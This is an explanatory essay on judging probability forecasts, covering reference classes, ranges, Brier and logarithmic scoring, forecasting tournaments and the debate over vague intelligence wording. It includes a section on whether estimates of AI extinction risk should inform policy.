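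Almost any event has precedents if it is described broadly enough. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) quotes Tetlock's example of Greece leaving the euro. This looked unprecedented in 2015 because no country had ever left. Tetlock pointed out that it could also count as a failed negotiation, a country's withdrawal from an international agreement, or a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before.

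Forecasters still have to choose which group of past events to use, which is known as the reference class problem. Suppose the fighting stopped within three months in 12 of 60 past wars between two states, but in five of the nine where talks had already begun. The chance of a ceasefire is 20% based on the first group and 56% based on the second. The nine wars are more like the present one, but nine is a small number. A forecaster who also looked for the same mediators and the same kind of border would soon have no wars left. Von Mises thought there was no end to this narrowing, and there is no formula for deciding when to stop.

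Choosing a reference class is a real problem, but its size varies. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's choice of records might change the estimated risk of a car accident by 20%, which still leaves the estimate good enough to run a business. The choice matters more in international politics. Anyone who rejected every probability that depends on a debatable reference class would also have to reject the probabilities used in car insurance. It makes more sense to ask how much the estimate changes with the class. A ceasefire forecast that could be 20% or 56% is less reliable than one that stays between 25% and 30%.

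### A range instead of a point

Someone who can't decide between 20% and 56% could report both. Many philosophers think this is the honest response to thin evidence, and that a person can have an imprecise probability, which is a range instead of a single number. It is like a committee in which each member has a precise probability that fits the evidence and revises it when news arrives. The range is wide when the members disagree and narrows as evidence builds up.

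Stating a probability as a range keeps much of what Knight and Keynes wanted, because it shows a listener how much evidence the opinion rests on. The chance of a coin landing heads is given as 50%, while a boxer's chance of beating a wrestler might be given as 20% to 80%. Even a range that wide is more informative than "nobody can know".

A range of probabilities isn't always enough to make a decision. Suppose the shipping company should send its vessel only if the chance of a ceasefire is above 40%. A range of 10% to 30% or 50% to 70% settles the matter. But if the range is 20% to 56%, some members of the committee would send the ship and others would not, so the company needs another rule. It could always plan for the worst case, but like the cautious patient choosing a treatment, it would then ignore its own best estimate. It could use the middle of the range, but then it would be relying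 on a single number again.

The philosopher Adam Elga has pressed this difficulty with a pair of bets, adapted here to tickets. Suppose a person puts the chance of a ceasefire between 30% and 70%, and someone offers them a ticket for 45 cents that pays a dollar if there is a ceasefire. At worst the ticket is worth 30 cents, so a cautious person refuses. They are then offered a ticket that pays a dollar if there is no ceasefire, at the same price, and refuse it for the same reason. Together the two tickets would have cost 90 cents and paid a dollar for certain. Anyone with a single consistent probability would have bought at least one of them, since either a ceasefire or no ceasefire must have a chance of 50% or more.

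Defenders of ranges reply that a sensible person would consider both offers together and buy both tickets. That works if the person knows the second offer is coming. Otherwise, the person needs to keep track of what they have already turned down, and philosophers disagree about how they should do this.

Ranges also don't remove arbitrary precision. A person who can't explain why their probability is 37% and not 38% will find it just as hard to explain why their range begins at 20% and not 19%. And a range can be too cautious, since a test on 888,328 geopolitical forecasts found that rounding them to coarser categories made them less accurate. A forecaster can give both a best estimate and a range, and use the estimate when a decision can't wait.

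### The chance that AI causes human extinction

All these arguments apply to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. The event has never happened, and experts' estimates differ by huge factors. Some people want governments to act on these numbers, but Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that governments shouldn't.

A forecaster could justify such a number with past cases, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't think any of them help. People have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. They say none of these helps predict whether people will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

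A good theory can support a probability estimate when there are no past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that wiped out a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Physics gives a rough estimate of how large an impact would have to be to ruin the world's agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the outcome depends on future technology and how people govern it.

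Forecasters are left with their own judgment, which varies widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of these experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero.

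Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions isn't enough reason to trust a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk. Skill at predicting elections needn't carry over to extinction, and you can't tell from ordinary records whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, even when the chance is one in a million. By their calculation, it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score.

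That figure is so large because the two imaginary forecasters answer different questions, and chance differences between their questions outweigh the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, a rough calculation suggests that about 80,000 would be enough, including some 800 about events with a true chance below 1%. That is still far more than the 500 or so questions in the intelligence tournaments, so the practical point holds, although detecting such a bias would be difficult rather than hopeless.

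Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring systems also give an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens, which encourages forecasters to give a higher number. None of this shows how large the exaggeration is, or rules out errors in the other direction.

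### No number, an untested number and a number for governments

People who argue about probability estimates for a one-off event often treat three separate claims as one: that the event has no probability, that nobody has tested the estimate, and that governments shouldn't use it.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the blogger Scott Alexander that there is nothing wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, and they describe their own objection as empirical. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, the theory that people should hold beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Their description of subjective probabilities as "feelings dressed up as numbers" invites that criticism, but the criticism doesn't answer their main argument, because a Bayesian can agree that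 an opinion is a probability and still think it is a poor guide.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to say that the probability of extinction from AI is untested. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus defends probabilities partly because they let people see who has consistently predicted AI progress well. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of AI milestones. But a good record of predicting what AI models will be able to do next year is only weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, which depends on events that no forecaster has yet been tested on.

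Whether governments should use the number is partly a political question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a state that restricts people's freedom has to justify it with reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not enough. They also point out that, for a population of eight billion, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, and a 0.01% chance to 800,000. A government using cost-benefit analysis might adopt drastic measures at 1% and modest ones at 0.01%.

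Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the risk of extinction from AI is negligible. A reader replied under their essay that uncertainty applies in both directions, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high. This is a strong objection, because a government that decides not to restrict AI also exposes people to whatever risk there is. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a confident claim about an event they consider too uncertain to forecast.

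Another reader objected that forecasts of extinction from AI lack a clear baseline. An asteroid's chance of hitting Earth if nobody intervenes is well defined, and a government can compare it with the chance after an attempt to deflect the asteroid. But AI companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a usable product, so it is unclear what "if nobody intervenes" would mean. A government also can't work out from a single probability of extinction how much any particular law would reduce it.

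The numbers may still help with some decisions. A PhD student studying AI risk, commenting on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, argued that such a probability matters only in relation to the level at which someone would act differently. The median expert's and median superforecaster's estimates differ by a factor of eight, but both support a safety measure that is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%. They disagree about a measure that is worth taking only above 1%, and nobody can tell from their records which of them to believe.

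As of late 2026, the tournament's question about 2100 has more than 70 years left to run, so scores can't settle the dispute, and if the answer turns out to be yes, nobody will be alive to calculate them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that better evidence or theory could one day make the estimates worth using. For now, they have a good case against basing a costly policy on one of these estimates alone, but a weaker case for leaving the risk out of policy.

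### When it is reasonable not to give a number

Some questions are too vague to have a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a Metaculus question on whether machines will match human intelligence, defined by results in graduate exams, before 2040. Forecasters put the chance at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but thought this definition of intelligence too weak to matter much for policy. Someone who has a richer idea of intelligence in mind, but can't say what would count as matching it, is right to ask for a clearer question before giving a number.

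People can also decline because they don't need an answer. Working out a good probability takes time, and Kay has no reason to spend it on a horse race. It is also wise to refuse a bet with someone who may know more, whatever one thinks the odds are.

The hardest case is a person who has an opinion but expects others to misuse any number attached to it. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, which many experts would find alarming. A scientist who expects a rough guess to end up in a law or headline without its caveats may reasonably keep it private, or offer a range and the reasons for it. But silence before a public decision also has a drawback, because officials will then rely on their own guesses or someone else's.

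Declining to give a probability is much harder to defend when the person then acts as if they had an answer. A shipping manager who says that nobody can know about the ceasefire, and then sends the vessel because "it'll probably be fine", has made a probability judgement that nobody else can examine. A colleague could ask whether a ceasefire is more or less likely than heads on a coin toss, or than a six on a die. Most people can answer at least one of these questions, which is enough to give a range of probabilities. If the manager can't answer either, they have no grounds for saying "probably".

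## How a probability can be judged right or wrong

The shipping manager could replace "probably" with a number, but a sceptic might say that nobody can check the number either. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can claim to have been right if it rains and point to the other 30% if it doesn't, so the forecast seems impossible to get wrong.

One event can't refute a probability other than 0% or 100%, which is why Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* describes any such probability as "something of a hedge". A single result is still weak evidence about which forecast was better. If one forecaster said there was a 70% chance of rain and another said 40%, a dry day favours the second by two to one, because the second gave it a 60% chance and the first only 30%. But a wet day tomorrow, with the same forecasts, would nearly cancel this out, so people who mark single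 forecasts right or wrong are reacting mostly to luck.

Probabilities can be judged right or wrong when a forecaster has made many forecasts, because it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that American rain forecasts pass this test. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Jeffrey Friedman, 2025) uses more than 60,000 judgements to show that national security officials are badly overconfident.

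Early weather forecasters were less accurate than later ones. Brier checked 85 early forecasts and found that when the chance given was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. Those forecasts were wrong, though no one could have shown this from a single dry day.

### Twenty days of forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on ten days, and it rains on seven of them. On ten other days the forecaster says 20%, and it rains on two. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated because, in each group of days, the share with rain matched the forecast probability.

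The Brier score is

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (probability − result)²

where N is the number of forecasts, Σ means adding up over all of them, and the result is 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day. On the 70% days, the seven wet days add 0.09 each and the three dry days add 0.49 each, which makes 2.1. On the 20% days, the two wet days add 0.64 each and the eight dry days add 0.04 each, which makes 1.6. The total is 3.7, and dividing it by 20 gives a score of 0.185.

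If a newspaper printed these forecasts as "rain" and "no rain", it would be wrong on five of the 20 days. Those answers count as forecasts of 100% and 0%, so each wrong one scores 1 and each right one scores 0, which gives the newspaper an average of 0.25. Someone who said 50% every day would have got the same score without knowing anything about the weather, even though the newspaper was right 75% of the time. Someone who always gave the base rate of 45% (it rained on nine of the 20 days) would have scored 0.2475, slightly better than the newspaper.

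Brier expected some forecasters to try giving only probabilities of zero or one, and wrote that anyone who hoped to beat the scoring system this way was "fooling nobody but himself".

### Why calibration is cheap

Murphy explained where such differences come from in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which splits the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

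Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formula for each part, rewritten here with simpler symbols:

- calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − fₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) × (fₖ − b)²
- base-rate uncertainty = b × (1 − b)

Here pₖ is one of the probabilities the forecaster used, nₖ is the number of days given that probability, fₖ is the share of those days on which it rained, and b is the base rate. Calibration error measures how far the forecaster's probabilities were from how often it rained. Resolution measures how far the share of rainy days in each group was from the base rate, where a group is all the days given the same probability. Base-rate uncertainty depends only on the weather, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts the same days.

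The forecaster's calibration error is 0. It rained on 70% of the days in one group and 20% in the other, each 25 percentage points from the base rate of 45%, so the resolution is 0.25², or 0.0625. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.45 × 0.55, or 0.2475. The score is 0 − 0.0625 + 0.2475 = 0.185, as before.

| Forecasts for the two groups of days | Calibration error | Resolution | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
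|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 20% | 0 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.185 |
| 90% and 5% | 0.0313 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.2163 |
| "Rain" and "no rain" | 0.065 | 0.0625 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 45% every day | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 50% every day | 0.0025 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |

The person who says 45% every day is as well calibrated as the forecaster, even without looking at the sky. *Calibration in Context* (2026) points out that such a forecast is calibrated but doesn't discriminate between cases at all. Tannenbaum and colleagues give the example of always saying that a randomly picked baseball team has a 50% chance of winning. Calibration takes little more than a good estimate of the base rate, which a forecaster can get from old records.

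The newspaper has the opposite problem. It separates wetter days from drier ones as well as the forecaster does, and all of its extra error comes from the numbers it attaches to them. A reader who kept a diary could learn that "rain" means about 70% and "no rain" about 20%. Replacing the newspaper's forecasts with those figures would lower its score to 0.185. Siegert shows that calibration error is exactly the amount by which this kind of translation would lower the score. No translation can help the person who says 45% every day, because nobody can learn from a constant forecast which days are wetter.

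Forecasts may also have good resolution because the events are easy to predict. Issues in Science and Technology mentions Oregon's Willamette Valley, where people could often be right by predicting rain in winter and none in summer. For this reason, Siegert considers the long-run average a poor standard of comparison in many cases. Siegert scored forecasts of European summer temperatures from 1983 to 2009 with a measure similar to the Brier score, where lower is better. The forecasts scored 0.138, compared with 0.22 for the average of all the summers. But a simple rule based on the previous summer's temperature scored 0.18, so the forecasts' advantage over it was only about half as large.

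### Why honest reporting is best

Forecasters who know the scoring system might report a probability they don't believe. Brier complained that under many earlier systems, forecasters could find it easier to work out how to score well than to predict the weather.

The Brier score removes the temptation. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is p but reports q. If it rains, the score is (1 − q)², and if it stays dry, the score is q². The forecaster therefore expects

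p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out gives p − 2pq + q². Aldous (2021), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, writes the same quantity as

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p) by reporting a different number. The other part is a square, so it is never below zero and equals zero only when q = p. Reporting p therefore gives the lowest expected score. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.21 from reporting 70%, 0.25 from reporting either 50% or 90%, and 0.30 from reporting 100%.

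Squaring the gap is essential. If the score were the plain gap between the probability and the result, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming 100%. Since lower scores are better, forecasters would do best by rounding their beliefs to yes or no.

Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if forecasters expect a better score from reporting the probability they believe than from reporting any other. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of this idea, in 1956. Such a rule encourages forecasters to report their beliefs honestly, but doesn't ensure that those beliefs are accurate.

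### Being certain and wrong

The main alternative is the logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper:

logarithmic score = −log(probability given to what happened)

A lower score is better under this rule too. With natural logarithms, a 70% forecast of rain scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't. The two scoring rules differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong.

| Chance of rain given for a day that stayed dry | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
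|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Unlimited |

The forecaster's average logarithmic score over the 20 days is 0.556, compared with 0.688 for always saying 45% and 0.693 for always saying 50%. The newspaper's loss becomes infinite at its first mistake and stays infinite however many other answers are correct.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. They also warn that two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, however many forecasts there are. Over many events that each have a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 0.1% will get a better Brier score than one who always says 3%, but a worse logarithmic score. An organisation that could be ruined by an event it had almost ruled out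 has good reason to prefer the logarithmic ranking. For a contest among volunteers, the Brier score may be more sensible, because one careless "100%" that turns out wrong won't ruin a forecaster's score for the year.

### How many forecasts are enough

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will have lucky and unlucky runs. The former trader Nassim Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, gives the standard formula for the sampling error in a frequency, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n independent forecasts. For 20 forecasts of 70%, this is

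√(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.10

or about ten percentage points. If the chance of rain really is 70% each time, the number of wet days will fall between 10 and 18 in about 97% of such sets. A forecaster who gets 13 wet days out of 20 could easily be calibrated, overconfident or underconfident. It takes 84 forecasts of 70% to bring the error down to five points, and 525 to bring it down to two. The neat results in the 20-day example are themselves unusual, because a forecaster with exactly the right probabilities would get seven wet days in one group and two in the other only about 8% of the time.

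Forecasts are even harder to judge when the questions are linked. Someone who gives a 70% chance to each of 20 events that all depend on the same ceasefire may see nearly all of them happen or nearly all of them fail to happen. A correlation of only 0.2 between the results raises the sampling error from 10 percentage points to 22, about what it would be with four independent questions.

It is also hard to tell which of two forecasters is better. When an event has a true chance of 50%, a forecaster who says 60% gets a Brier score that is on average only 0.01 worse than that of one who says 50%. But the first forecaster's score on a single question will be either 0.16 or 0.36, depending on luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) concludes that when the true chances are near 50%, skill explains only a tiny part of the variation in Brier scores.

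Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions. When one contestant's probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points and another's by 15, the better forecaster won about three-quarters of the time. Aldous then entered 300 contestants whose typical errors ranged evenly from zero to 30 percentage points. The winner was most often somewhere around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won. The best contestants all gave nearly the same correct probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same, while some of the many less accurate contestants happened to err in the right direction often enough to beat them.

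Better forecasters won more often when Aldous made the whole field in the simulation less accurate. The simulation also assumed that contestants' errors were independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to make the same mistakes. Aldous quotes the tournament organisers' finding that superforecasters stayed accurate for two more years, over hundreds of questions, whereas people who had won by luck should have slipped back towards the average.

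Forecasters who choose their own questions can improve their scores without becoming more skilful, by skipping uncertain ones. The forecaster with a score of 0.185 would expect it to get worse if they answered a question with a true chance between about 25% and 75%, even if they knew that chance exactly. Forecasters can therefore be compared fairly only if they answer the same questions.

### Vague words, rare events and distant dates

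Nobody can score a forecast unless it states a number and a clear event. In October 2005, when people feared an outbreak of bird flu, a survey asked public health experts for the chance that the virus would start spreading efficiently between humans within three years. Most said around 10%, but some gave much higher figures. Issues in Science and Technology points out that the enormous press coverage never mentioned such a probability. When no pandemic came, the public couldn't tell whether officials had exaggerated the danger or sensibly warned of something unlikely but deadly.

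Ordinary records can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks, because even a clearly stated probability may remain untested when the event is rare. If 500 independent questions each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a "yes", there is a 61% chance that every answer will be "no".

Questions about distant dates take too long to score, and they can also weaken the incentive to be honest. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a proper score can stop being proper if forecasters care about when they receive their reward. Suppose a question asks whether two countries will sign a treaty within ten years. If they sign, they will probably do so soon, and the forecaster is paid at once. If they don't, the forecaster waits ten years for a payment that feels worth half as much as one made now. With a reward of one minus the Brier score, a forecaster who believes the chance is 30%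 does best to report 46%, because a good score is worth more to them if the treaty is signed.

### When only first place counts

The proof that honesty is best assumes that forecasters want the best possible expected score, but in many contests they want to beat everyone else.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for a prize that goes to the better Brier score. One believes an event has an 80% chance, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first can win only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reports 95% instead, they win if the event happens. By their own estimate, this raises their chance of winning to 80%, even though it worsens their expected Brier score.

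Some contestants do choose their forecasts to win a prize. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results on Kaggle, a site for data science competitions. Landgraf explained that the winning method modelled each team's chance of winning and the forecasts that rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. The Good Judgment Project gave superforecaster status only to the top 2%, so its volunteers also had some reason to exaggerate.

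*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) notes that when there are many questions, contestants may exaggerate on only a few of them, so their forecasts differ little, on average, from what they believe. Organisers can also collect every forecast before the first event, so that a contestant who is ahead near the end cannot protect the lead by copying the nearest rival.

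Witkowski and colleagues prove that a contest with a single winner can always make honest forecasting strictly the best strategy only if the winner is chosen partly by chance. They propose a lottery in which contestants who score better relative to the others have a higher chance of winning the prize. When there are many independent events, they hold one lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Given enough events, the most accurate forecaster is almost certain to win.

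### How bad the flood will be

The score for a yes/no forecast doesn't depend on how much the event matters. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to a naval skirmish and a 10% chance to a world war would get the same score for each if both happened.

The shop owner deciding about sandbags knew that a flood would do $1,000 of damage, so a probability was enough to make the decision. Suppose the town then builds a flood wall that cuts the chance of a flood from 30% to 5%, but any flood that breaks through will do $20,000 of damage. The expected loss rises from $300 to $1,000, even though a flood is much less likely.

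*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) distinguishes predictions with a yes/no result from real situations in which the gain or loss can vary. In his 2019 paper, Taleb describes a trader who tells the boss that the market will probably go up. The boss is furious to find that the trader has bet on a fall. But if there is a 70% chance of a 1% rise and a 30% chance of a 10% fall, both the forecast and the bet are right, because the average result is a loss of 2.3%.

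Taleb argues that the problem is most serious for "fat-tailed" quantities, where a few extreme cases make up much of the total. Adults over two metres tall average only slightly more than that, while wars that kill more than 100,000 people may kill far more on average. If death tolls followed the pattern in which 20% of people own 80% of the land, these wars would kill about 700,000 people on average. Multiplying the probability of such a war by 100,000 would then greatly underestimate the expected deaths.

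In 2022 Taleb and two co-authors called superforecasting a "masquerade". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022) that the tournaments were never meant to measure extreme risks. The organisers had picked events that experts gave a 10% to 90% chance, to avoid questions so hard that hardly anyone could improve or so easy that nearly everyone would be right. Tetlock and his colleagues added that better forecasts of these events could still give early warning of larger ones. In their rough illustration, officials who want to catch half of all real threats would have to accept false alarms in 31% of harmless cases with ordinary forecasters, but only 16% with superforecasters.

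Tetlock and colleagues conceded that these gains probably shrink towards zero as events get rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly. But they argued that people who want precautions against extreme risks also depend on probabilities, whether or not they state them. Someone can invent a catastrophe for any new technology, and a government that can't prepare for all of them has to decide which are too unlikely to plan for.

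In *The Probability Conflation* (2023), Taleb, Richman and colleagues rejected the idea that the two approaches complement each other. They wrote that when losses are fat-tailed, skill at estimating the chance of passing a threshold gives no information about the expected loss beyond it. They also asked whether refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference in any practical situation.

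The difference between 15% and 17% matters to anyone whose decision depends on a threshold between them. If sandbags cost $160 and would prevent $1,000 of flood damage, the shop owner should buy them at 17% but not at 15%. Few single decisions are that close, but an insurer that sets thousands of prices would soon notice an error of two percentage points. Tetlock and colleagues chose an easier case, a president who learns in late 2019 that the chance of a pandemic in 2020 has risen from 1% to 10%.

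Taleb and colleagues have a stronger argument when they object that a yes/no forecast leaves out the size of the loss. Forecasters can partly meet this objection by answering several yes/no questions, such as whether flood water will rise above ten centimetres, half a metre or two metres. Taleb points out that matching an open-ended loss exactly would take infinitely many such questions. A shop owner can manage with three or four, because a flood can't destroy more than the shop and its stock. In a war or a pandemic, much of the expected harm may come from events larger than any before, and nobody has a track record of forecasting those.

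## Words, numbers and the charge of false precision

Scoring a forecast requires a number, but the analysts who advise governments about wars and elections have mostly used words. In March 1951, for example, the US intelligence agencies concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, describes what happened next in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A few days after the estimate appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the planner, whose staff had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was 20 to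 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

Kent was most troubled that the board members had failed to communicate with one another. One thought the odds were four to one against an attack on Yugoslavia, another thought they were four to one in favour, and both had approved the same sentence. If they had written down numbers, they would have noticed the disagreement and could have debated it.

### "A fair chance" in Cuba

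A vague phrase may also have misled President Kennedy before the Bay of Pigs invasion of April 1961, in which a US-backed force of Cuban exiles tried to overthrow Fidel Castro and was defeated within three days. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) retells the story from a 1979 history by Peter Wyden. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the US armed services, privately put the chance of success at about 30% but in writing called it "a fair chance". General David Gray, who wrote the report, said they had expected people to take this as "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable.

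In their memorandum of 3 February 1961 to the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, the Joint Chiefs of Staff did write of "a fair chance of ultimate success", but they gave no percentage. They were assessing an earlier plan to land near the town of Trinidad, and they warned that ultimate success would depend on a sizeable popular uprising or on more troops.

According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, Kennedy and his advisers discussed this assessment on 8 February. The Joint Chiefs later called the Bay of Pigs plan "feasible" but less promising than the Trinidad plan. Kennedy still had doubts until 13 April, when a Marine colonel who had helped train the exiles sent a very confident telegram. A percentage might therefore not have stopped the invasion. But if Kennedy had read "30%" in February, he would have known that his military advisers expected the Trinidad plan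 to fail, and that they must think the Bay of Pigs plan even less likely to succeed.

### Why analysts still prefer words

Many analysts also think numbers would mislead people by making judgements look more precise than they are. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the US agencies' joint estimates, explained in 2007 that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asks how a six-in-ten chance differs from a seven-in-ten chance, apart from greater conviction, and argues that an analyst who picks either is still relying on "gut feeling". The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) similarly explains that analysts use words because most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could look too precise.

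Even Kent took this objection seriously. He and a colleague, Max Foster, first drew up a chart of 11 phrases with odds attached, then dropped it because their evidence couldn't support such sharp distinctions. Their second chart had five levels, from "almost certain" (about 93%) down to "almost certainly not" (about 7%). Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", objected even to that. One accused Kent of trying to give language "a bogus precision".

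Kent also kept a place for questions that nobody could answer. He wanted analysts to reserve the bare word "possible" for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate at all, and never to write "serious possibility" or "distinct possibility" again. Analysts weren't free to write "It is impossible to estimate", he complained, because officials would ask what they were paid for. (Vague wording can also protect an analyst's career.)

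People who warn of false precision may be making either of two claims. One is that analysts can't tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance, so the extra detail is noise. The other is that readers will mistake a hunch for a calculation and trust it too much. Researchers can test the first claim by removing the detail from analysts' forecasts and checking whether they become less accurate. This test won't show how readers react, since a forecast of 60% could be more accurate than "likely" and readers could still trust it too much.

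### The tournament

Friedman and colleagues ran such a test on forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered the intelligence tournaments run by IARPA. The agency supplied the questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Volunteers entered percentages online and could change them until each question closed.

The project randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave a random subset an hour's training in probability. It won the competition with entries made by pooling the volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records, and pushing the combined figure closer to 0% or 100%.

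The test covered 380 yes/no questions and 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers, who had each made at least 25 forecasts in a year. Most were men (83%) and US citizens (74%), and their average age was 40. Nobody told them how finely to divide the probability scale. About half of their forecasts were multiples of ten, and another quarter were multiples of five.

### Turning percentages into words

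The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bands and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band. They used several sets of bands, each matching a way analysts express uncertainty.

Phrases such as "we judge" or "we believe" mean only that something is more likely than not, so they divide probabilities into two bands, with midpoints of 25% and 75%. (Kent, too, took "we believe" to mean about 75%.) Low, moderate and high confidence make three bands, with midpoints of about 17%, 50% and 83%. Standard probability words make seven bands. The researchers tried seven equal bands and the unequal ones in the current US guidelines, where "likely" covers 55% to 80% and so becomes 67.5%, the midpoint.

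Suppose a forecaster gives a 97% chance to something that then happens. The Brier score for that forecast is 0.0009. If the forecast is rounded to the midpoint of one of seven equal bands, it becomes 93% and scores 0.005. With three bands it becomes 83% and scores 0.028, and with two it becomes 75% and scores 0.063.

Rounding could also have improved the scores, because people tend to be overconfident. If events that a forecaster puts at 95% happen only 80% of the time, those forecasts will score 0.183 on average. Changing them all to 83% would improve the average to 0.161. The critics of precise numbers would then have had a strong case, since vaguer forecasts would have been more accurate.

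For each question, Friedman and colleagues calculated a group's average Brier score before and after rounding. If the score rose from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, they counted a loss of 25%. They averaged these losses across all questions.

| Group | Average score before rounding | Loss with the official seven bands | Loss with seven equal bands | Loss with three bands | Loss with two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
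| All forecasters | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding made every group less accurate, especially the best forecasters, because their forecasts contained the most information. Even untrained people working alone became 15% less accurate when their forecasts were rounded to two bands.

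The superforecasters' percentage losses are so large partly because their scores on some questions were already close to zero, where even a small change is a large percentage. But their median loss with two bands was still 142%. A forecaster limited to saying 25% or 75% can't score better than 0.0625 on any question, and the superforecasters had averaged 0.032 or better on half of the questions.

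The official seven bands reduced accuracy much less, by under 1% for the whole group. That loss was consistent but would rarely matter to anyone making a decision. So the test gives strong evidence against "we judge" and against using confidence levels as probabilities, but only weak evidence against a good set of seven phrases, except when the forecaster is unusually skilled. The test also assumes that readers take "likely" to mean exactly 67.5%. Real readers don't, so words probably lose more accuracy in practice than the table shows.

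### Easy questions and extreme forecasts

Friedman and colleagues checked whether the losses came only from easy forecasts, such as a 99% made the day before a deadline. They separated out 109,240 forecasts that were made in a question's last two weeks and were within five points of 0% or 100%, then split the rest into three equal groups by how far ahead they were made. The results were broadly the same in each group. The region and topic of a question also made little difference.

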